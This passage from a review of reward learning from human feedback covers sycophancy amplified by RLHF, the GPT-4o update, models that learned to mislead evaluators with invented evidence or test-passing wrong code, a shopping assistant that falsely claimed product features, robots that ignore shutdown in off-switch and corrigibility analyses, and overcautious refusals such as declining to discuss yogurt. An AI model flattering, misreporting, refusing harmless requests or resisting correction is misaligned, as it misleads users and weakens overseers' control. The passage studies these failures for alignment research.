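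The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs they affect. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the closest pairs or the clearest ones. Swapping the closest pairs reversed 40% of one reward model's preferences, nearly as many as making the labels uninformative (44%), while swapping the clearest pairs reversed only 23%.

### When training amplifies sycophancy

The best-documented case of this problem is *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear. As described earlier, people rated an assistant that put accuracy first as less satisfying than more agreeable ones, so a reward learned from such ratings may favour agreement.

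*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out when training makes this worse. Let $p$ be the share of the original model's answers that agree with a user's false belief, $r$ the learned reward and $η$ the strength of optimisation. In its ideal form, RLHF with the usual penalty multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{ηr}$ and rescales. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\left(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

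where $m_{\text{agree}}$ and $m_{\text{correct}}$ are the averages of $e^{ηr}$ over the agreeing and the correcting answers, and $Z$ is its average over all answers. Sycophancy grows exactly when $m_{\text{agree}}$ is larger. Under weak optimisation, this just means that agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose half of the answers agree with the user and the other half correct the user. Of the agreeing answers, 95% score 0 and 5% are charming enough to score 3, for an average of 0.15. Every correction scores 0.5. At η = 0.5 the share of agreeing answers falls to 48%, but at η = 1 it rises to 54% and at η = 2 to 89%. A developer who tested only weak optimisation would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

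If the Bradley-Terry model holds, agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of people choosing agreement over correction is positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most votes and still have the lower average reward. For example, if people choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is slightly negative and weak optimisation reduces sycophancy.

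The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. As N grew, best-of-N made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The direction of the effect matched the theory, but the overall effect of training depends on the mix of questions users ask.

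### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

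User ratings also affected the decision to launch. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, and it put the users' reactions ahead of the testers' doubts. If users rate flattery highly, a company that relies on similar ratings for both training and testing will approve a flattering model.

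This is good evidence that user feedback can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence about how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed the model's memory and used fresher data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests that such ratings might be especially risky because a person who rates answers to their own question may share a mistaken belief that the question contains. The paper doesn't test this conjecture.

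### More approval without more correctness

Training can also teach a model to make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had a few minutes to check each computer program or answer about a long passage. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely improved. People also accepted more of the wrong outputs. Some answers cited invented evidence, and some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

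A newer study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), found a larger effect when people could check even less. Customers of its simulated shopping assistant could see only prices. The study compared Llama-3-8b, a small language model, before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction.

| What the assistant's data said about the feature the customer wanted | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
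| --- | --- | --- |
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to estimate the probability the model assigned to each feature. They concluded that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them. Because the model was so small and was trained only for immediate customer satisfaction, it is a poor guide to how often current assistants mislead people, but it clearly shows what happens when the reward omits something people would care about later.

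### When a system stops accepting correction

Misread feedback can also affect whether a system lets people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. If the robot is unsure what the person wants, it can learn from the person's decision. A perfectly rational person stops only harmful actions, so the robot never gains by disabling its switch. If the person makes mistakes, the robot has to weigh them against its own uncertainty.

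Suppose a guide robot plans a 14-step walk to the goal. The walk is worth 10 - 14 = -4 if the walker dislikes steps and 10 + 14 = 24 if they enjoy them. Stopping is worth 0. The robot assumes the walker decides wrongly 10% of the time. Under the earlier prior, the walker has an 80% chance of disliking steps, so going ahead is worth 1.6 on average and asking is worth 4.0. The robot therefore asks.

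Now suppose the robot has watched the three long walks from the first section and wrongly assumed that the walker knew the cliff path was safe. It is over 99% sure that the walker enjoys steps. The robot values going ahead at 23.8 and asking at only 21.5, because it expects any refusal to be a mistake. It would ask only if it thought the walker erred less than about once in 1,000 decisions. The walker in fact dislikes steps and needs the chance to refuse, but the robot goes ahead without asking.

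Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that some disobedience is worthwhile. In their model, a person gives orders and the robot uses them to infer a reward function, a weighted sum of known features. They prove that a robot with the right model and prior does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and does better if the person sometimes orders the wrong thing. As it learns, it eventually obeys only the best orders. The main analysis assumes that no decision affects later ones.

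Milli and colleagues then gave the robot wrong models. A wrong β made no difference to a robot that used the single best-fitting reward function, though it could change the actions of a robot that averaged over possible reward functions. Missing features did more harm. In simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. For example, a robot whose reward function has no term for cliffs may treat an order to avoid one as an error. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still eventually outperformed blindly obedient ones. The researchers therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few, and erring towards obedience for now.

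Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the theorem assumes away the situation a shutdown button is for. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. In Carey's example, an action is equally likely to be worth 2 or -50, but a sign error makes a faulty robot calculate 2 or 54, so it takes the action whatever the person says. If one robot in ten has this fault, the -50 outcomes lower the average result by 2.5 points, while no part of the game can earn more than 2.

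Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to use it. Hard-wiring obedience to the shutdown command raises the best average result to 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid the place where the command works. Carey wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The examples are deliberately extreme, so they show that deference can fail completely but not how often it would.

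Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game, replied to a similar criticism from Eliezer Yudkowsky in an exchange published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell says that a system becomes certain of a terrible goal only if its prior rules out the true one. He adds that people would still do very well if the prior included a goal that delivers 99.9% of the value. Yudkowsky answers that a system stops asking once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it isn't certain. He also says that any rule anyone can now write down would lead the system far from what people want.

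Russell's point is sound if the best available goal is that close in value. But the theorems in the previous section show that a small error in the feedback model doesn't guarantee this. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay that varies the assumptions of the off-switch game, gives a more modest defence. Its robots sometimes ignore a shutdown command, but when they do, they typically wait or propose something else and are unlikely to carry out the rejected plan. This defence applies to robots that still learn from the refusal, so it doesn't cover Carey's faulty robot.

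A robot can also be impossible to correct even when it has no bug. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. For the first shape, the person's only good move is to place a block at the side. For the second, placing it at the side or on top is equally good. If the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the second shape and assumes the person is just building, a side block can't raise its confidence in the first shape above 50%. If the person wants the first shape, the robot will therefore finish the wrong one whatever the person does.

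If the robot assumes people choose moves to inform it, the side block resolves the ambiguity. This complicates Milli and Dragan's advice to assume people are being literal, since people may be unable to correct a robot that interprets them literally. But the builders can communicate only by placing blocks, and letting them say "no" would also solve their problem.

### Behaviour that comes from elsewhere

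These robots calculate the value of asking, but ordinary language models don't. Developers can train language models to accept correction directly, an approach that *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes to Christiano. The deference arguments therefore apply to language models only by analogy.

Human ratings may also matter less to models' behaviour than the experiments above suggest. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through every checkpoint of fully open training pipelines and concludes that it arises mainly in pretraining, where a model learns to predict text, and in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers. Earlier evidence was mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one study found sycophancy in pretrained models, but a later test of OpenAI's base models did not reproduce the result.

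The new finding is a strong reason not to blame annotators for all sycophancy. It is still compatible with amplification, because the formula above requires some agreeing answers to start from. How much preference training adds to sycophancy is still disputed, and the answer may differ between open pipelines and a product that trains on its users' ratings.

The other sources of behaviour reduce the need to interpret votes, but most bring human judgement back in another form.

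| Source | Where human judgement remains |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining | People wrote much of the text, including its flattery and mistakes |
| Example answers | People write or select them, or use a model that learned from people |
| Written principles | People choose the principles, and a person or model has to interpret them |
| Checkable tasks | People decide what counts as success and often write the tests |
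| AI judges | People write their instructions and supply much of their training data |

Checkable tasks offer the best protection against misread feedback, provided the check is thorough. Wen and colleagues imitated hurried evaluators with a reward that required programs to pass only the two simplest tests. Training produced programs that passed such tests but were wrong.

Written criteria can also work better than learned preferences. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), training on automatically scored checklists gave better results on most benchmarks than training on other automatic scores, although one reward model did much better on a general chat benchmark.

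AI judges don't get tired, but they can be sycophantic. Wu asked language models to compare answers and then pressed them to change their verdicts. The median model did so 91% of the time. In routine scoring nobody argues with the judge, so the figure overstates the problem there.

Combining several sources doesn't remove the risk either. OpenAI already had reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and its written principles when it added the thumbs ratings to GPT-4o's training. The result depended on how much weight people chose to give each signal.

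## Detecting a wrong model and limiting the harm

Several checks can help a developer find a wrong feedback model before training a system on it, rather than learning of the error from the system's behaviour. The first two need only the data already collected, and the others usually require asking new questions.

### Why held-out accuracy is a weak check

The usual check is to hold out some comparisons, fit the reward model to the rest, and count how often it scores the chosen answer higher in the held-out comparisons. A low count indicates that the model has too little data or ignores something annotators care about, but a high count is no evidence against a bias that annotators share, because their held-out choices contain the same bias.

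Accuracy also barely registers bad labels. In the label-swapping experiments described earlier, Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on about 160,000 comparisons. The test labels stayed as they were. These are the results for the smaller model, which started at roughly 67% accuracy:

| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's preference reversed |
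| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Wu measured the reward signal as the average gap in score between chosen and rejected answers. It halved when 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. **A developer watching only accuracy could lose half of the signal and notice a drop of two or three points.**

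If people choose the better answer 90% of the time and someone swaps 16% of the labels at random, the recorded rate falls to 77%, and its log-odds fall from 2.2 to 1.2. Most labels still favor the better answer, so the reward model's accuracy should hardly change. But in RLHF, the lower log-odds make the usual KL penalty about twice as strong relative to the reward.

The reversed preferences are more worrying. With 10% of labels swapped, about 6% of test pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so overall accuracy barely changed. Some of these reversals would happen even without bad labels, since *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that ten identically configured reward models gave the same answer different scores.

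Errors on close pairs did the most damage, and swapping the closest 30% of pairs nearly eliminated the signal in both models. But this test exaggerates the harm, because it reversed every close pair, and real annotators would get about half of them right.

In the best-of-64 test from the previous section, answers picked by the uncorrupted model scored 0.335 points higher than random answers. That gain fell to zero as corruption rose to 50%, but every corrupted model still gave its own picks higher scores as it chose from more answers.

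Better statistics can detect corrupted labels. Comparing a single corrupted model with a clean one, pair by pair, detected 10% corruption 64% of the time and 20% corruption every time, but this requires labels that the developer already knows are clean. Reading the data by hand is cruder but sometimes works better. Wu cites a scoring bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset that people found only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

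Accuracy is still useful for choosing between reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicted how well a reward model picks the best of many answers. Results after RLHF were harder to predict and depended partly on whether the reward model and the trained system came from the same family of models. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), two reward models did about equally well on preference tests but produced different results when used for training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points to the cause described in the previous section, which is that training changes which answers the system produces.

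### Calibration

A calibration check compares predicted probabilities with actual rates. When the model predicts a 70% chance that people choose the first answer, they should choose it about 70% of the time. The check can expose a wrong β, or a choice rule that predicts almost no mistakes on easy pairs when tired annotators still make some.

Calibration can look perfect even when every prediction is wrong. In the earlier example, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts 50% for every pair. If the software shuffles the order of the answers, people will choose the first one half the time, which matches the prediction. The fault shows up only when the developer checks each pair separately, so it helps to check calibration within groups, such as pairs with a large difference in length or pairs judged by one annotator.

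Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed several direct tests for circles in data that record how strongly one item beat the other. They note that researchers rarely check the assumption that circles don't occur, and they found substantial violations of it in real data. Such tests need several comparisons among the same items, but a typical chatbot dataset contains each pair only once.

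None of this helps with a bias that the reward model has learned accurately. If annotators choose the longer answer 60% of the time and the model predicts 60%, the model is well calibrated despite the bias.

### Repeated and reworded questions

Asking people the same question again, after a delay or with different wording, can show whether there was a stable preference to learn, as in the consistency tests of Ghafouri and colleagues. It also gives a ceiling for how accurately a model can predict their answers.

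*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had asked in the past. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal information about them, and the other without. Ten people judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later and chose the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

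Suppose a person gives their usual answer with probability p each time, independently. Two answers then agree with probability p² + (1 - p)², which is 68% when p is 80%. If p varies between pairs, the same 68% agreement implies an average p below 80%. So no reward model could predict more than about 80% of such answers, and a developer who got 78% should stop trying to improve the fit. With ten people, the ceiling is only a rough estimate.

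A bias that is stable passes this check. Someone who always prefers the longer answer will prefer it again on Thursday.

### Questions with known answers

To find out whether a steady, predictable preference is mistaken, a developer needs evidence other than more preferences. One option is to plant questions whose answers are known, such as a program with a hidden fault. Another is to assign people a goal, as Knox and colleagues did in their delivery van study, and check whether reward inference recovers it. These checks can reveal false beliefs, overlooked faults and a preference for confident prose. However, they cover only the planted questions, and annotators may behave differently on questions whose answers nobody knows.

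The answer key also has to be right. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in an early project to train a language model on human feedback, tended to reject annotators who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. This makes sense if annotators are meant to extend the researchers' judgement, which was the stated aim. But agreement with the researchers doesn't show that their judgement was good.

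The same idea works on a trained system. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), systems trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to describe the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, and one not used in training gave them low scores. A second reward model trained on votes with the same bias would have missed the fault, but anyone who read the refusals would have caught it.

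### Rival feedback models on the same data

The last check is to fit two or more feedback models to the same answers. If one predicts held-out answers clearly better, that is some evidence for it, but a model that predicts better can still infer a worse reward function (see earlier sections). The comparison is more useful for checking whether the choice of model matters. If every plausible model leads to the same recommended action, the developer can keep the simplest.

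The walker uses the long route 84% of the time. One feedback model implies that they enjoy steps and another that they fear a fall, and watching more walks under the same conditions won't show which is right. If someone puts up a fence and the walker sees it, the first model still predicts the long route 84% of the time, but the second predicts 27%. If the second model is right, five walks with the fence up will favour it by about 50 to 1 on average.

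*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) treats this more generally by considering all the reward functions that fit the feedback and the worst error any of them would allow. Only further feedback that rules out some of these functions can reduce that error.

### Giving suspicious votes less weight

Once a developer knows or suspects that some votes reflect a bias, the mildest remedy is to learn less from them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets β separately for each comparison:

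$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, θ is the threshold for suspicion, and k sets how sharply β falls as D passes θ. With the main experiment's settings of θ = 0.4 and k = 30, a vote with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.998 and one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002, so in practice the formula keeps some votes and discards others.

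The researchers tested it on multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring. For each question, the training data contained three votes for the biased answer and one for the right answer. They trained a reward model on these votes, then used it to train a language model.

| Training | Right answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 42.4% |
| Biased votes, fixed β | about 1.7% |
| Biased votes, β set by the judge | 67.6% |

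No fixed value of β helped, as expected, because changing β for every vote leaves the majority in place. The judge had to assess the chosen answer as well as the situation. On a smaller dataset, lowering β whenever the question seemed likely to provoke a bias gave the right answer 9% of the time, compared with 55% for judging the response alone. The first method did worse because it also discarded the votes of people who had avoided the bias.

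These results depend heavily on the judge. The share of right answers rose by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four where it was close to guessing. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias, because for some biases it reliably mistook the unbiased answer for the biased one. Those labels are one form of the outside assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary.

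The researchers generated all the votes from questions with agreed right answers instead of collecting them from people. A judge may recognise a textbook fallacy far more easily than an annotator's bias towards long answers. A judge trained on human text may share that bias, and would then approve the votes that most need discounting. The method also needs some annotators to get each kind of question right, because a β near 0 removes bad votes but doesn't supply good ones. The researchers acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people said risks paternalism, and reply that they do so only for biases that psychologists have documented well.

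### Changing how people answer

A designer can also keep the feedback model and change how people answer to fit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with the delivery-van game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. All participants learned the same point values and then compared pairs of clips. The researchers tried to make some participants judge by partial return and others by regret.

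In the first experiment, the screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret, which is possible only if the software already has the true reward function. In the second, people learned to work out the quantity themselves through practice pairs and corrections. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the share of answers that matched the intended quantity.

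| Change | People per group | Partial return: control group | Partial return: after the change | Regret: control group | Regret: after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Display | 39 to 43 | 49% | 75% | 56% | 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% | 76% | 69% | 75% |
| Training, then clips from a different game | 10 | 60% | 86% | 73% | 73% |
| Wording | 9 | 55% | 65% | 70% | 69% |

Displays shifted people towards both partial return and regret, and so did training when the game stayed the same. Training carried over to a new game only for partial return. This may be because regret is tiring to calculate, as people trained in it reported more trouble focusing. Changing the wording of the question had a significant effect only for partial return. In a version of the game with random teleports, neither new question significantly shifted people towards the quantity it was meant to encourage.

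Training people to follow a preference model corrects their feedback only if the inferred rewards improve, and conformity and reward quality didn't always improve together. People trained to use partial return did so, but the reward functions learned from their answers often led to poor policies. The comparisons rarely included clips that end early, which partial return needs, and adding 50 artificial comparisons with such clips helped. Training people in regret before the new game improved the learned rewards without making their answers conform more closely to the regret model.

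When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7, people trained in partial return averaged 4.2 and those trained in regret averaged 6.3. So partial-return training made people give some answers they thought were wrong. This isn't necessarily a problem, because "Which path has the higher score so far?" has a true answer, and a system can learn from it if its feedback model matches the question. The danger is in training that tells people what to value as well as how to compare, as real annotation guidelines often do. This experiment could not show that danger, because the researchers had supplied everyone's values in advance.

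Giving people more information is easier to defend. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that annotators who received guidelines and notes on each task improved a reward model's benchmark score by 1.1 points. Those who could also use search engines and strong language models improved it by 3.2 points. These aids help people judge how good an answer is, although people who consult a language model for facts may also pick up its preferences.

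### Response times and confidence

The time someone takes to vote may show how strong their preference is, which the vote itself doesn't record. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a standard model from psychology in which evidence for one option builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold. If the options differ in value by r, and the threshold is 1, then

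$$P(\text{choose the better}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2r}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{\tanh r}{r}$$

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 2. People choose the better option 99.8% of the time at r = 3 and almost always at r = 6, so votes hardly distinguish these two values of r. But the average response time falls from 0.33 to 0.17. Sawarni and colleagues prove that when values differ widely, using response times can greatly reduce the data needed. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that votes alone aren't always enough for a model to adapt to a new person's reward function from a few examples, and that adding response times removes this limitation.

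Both results assume that people decide in this way, and Sawarni and colleagues tested theirs only on data that were at least partly simulated. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on votes from 227 crowdworkers, ranking each worker's votes from fastest to slowest so that differences in speed between workers wouldn't matter. In simulations this kind of ranking had matched ordinary training with 61–83% of the data, but it did poorly with the crowdworkers' real response times. The workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, so their response times may have mostly reflected those tasks rather than the time they spent deciding.

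Using the stated strength of a preference ("slight" or "clear") raised the score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 points, which was not significant. Using agreement among the four people who judged each pair raised it by 3.0 points. So agreement is the best-supported of these signals, but it requires four votes per pair and is highest where everyone shares a bias.

Confidence may be more useful when the annotator is a machine. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small language model labelled comparisons for training a larger one. With one pair of models, training on only the 30% of labels the small model was most confident about gave a score of 71.3%, compared with 63.2% for all its labels and 61.8% for human labels. The score measures agreement with another reward model, so it doesn't prove that the small model judges better than people.

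UK AISI lists much of this as unsolved. It asks whether to discount a person's less confident votes or to discount poorly calibrated people altogether. It also asks whether discussion before rating helps, since discussion can have an outsize effect on a group's accuracy, and whether giving people time to reflect is worth collecting fewer votes. In its view, people should ideally decide quickly on very easy choices and on very hard ones, where more thought won't help. A system that treats fast answers as a sign of strong preference would then wrongly infer one when an annotator sensibly gives up on a very hard pair.

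### Keeping several feedback models in play

When no check can settle which feedback model is right, a system can keep several and average over them:

$$P(r \mid c) = \sum_m P(m \mid c)\,P(r \mid m, c)$$

Here m is a feedback model, and $P(m \mid c)$ is its probability after the response c. In the opening section, a system that assumed the walker was well informed became 99% sure, after three long walks, that the walker enjoys steps. If the system instead starts by treating all three accounts from that section as equally likely (the walker is well informed, afraid of a fall, or mixed up about the lengths), it stays at its prior, 80% sure that the walker dislikes steps, however many long walks it sees.

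At 80%, the guide robot from the previous section asks before setting out on a 14-step walk. If the walker dislikes steps, asking saves 3.6 points on average. If they enjoy steps, asking loses an average of 2.4 points, because they wrongly refuse one walk in ten. That average loss recurs on every trip until the robot gets a different kind of evidence, such as a walk past a fence.

For reward models, a cautious approach is to lower an answer's score where the models disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* proposes a training method that does this and proves that it reduces risk. However, its ten reward models differ only by chance, so their disagreement reflects noise in training rather than doubt about the feedback model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) states the necessary assumption that the reward is uncertain wherever it is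 badly wrong. This assumption fails when the models are trained on votes that favour length, because all ten will score padding highly.

The models therefore have to differ in what they assume about people. In the earlier example, a reward model gave padded answers 1.5 points and good short ones 1. Suppose a second model treats the preference for length as a bias and gives padded answers 0. If the system uses the lower of the two scores, it picks a good short answer whenever there is one. It will also mark down a long answer that needs its length, so it gives up some quality for safety.

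Adding more models makes this worse, and each one needs fitting. By Armstrong and Mindermann's result, no policy is safe under every model consistent with the behaviour, so someone has to decide which models are plausible enough to keep.

### A decision procedure

1. Decide whether the system must predict people or improve on them. For prediction, held-out accuracy and calibration within groups are enough.
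2. Before collecting data in bulk, run a pilot with repeated, reworded and planted questions. Rewrite or drop the questions that people answer inconsistently.
3. Fit at least two feedback models that differ in the most doubtful assumption. If they recommend the same actions where the system will operate, keep the simpler one.
4. If they disagree, look for a question or setting in which they predict different answers, and collect data there.
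5. If that is impossible, first improve what annotators can see and know, then give suspect votes less weight, and let the system ask or hold back where the models still disagree.
6. Train in small steps and have people check the outputs against something other than the learned reward. Stop if the reward keeps rising and the other measure doesn't.
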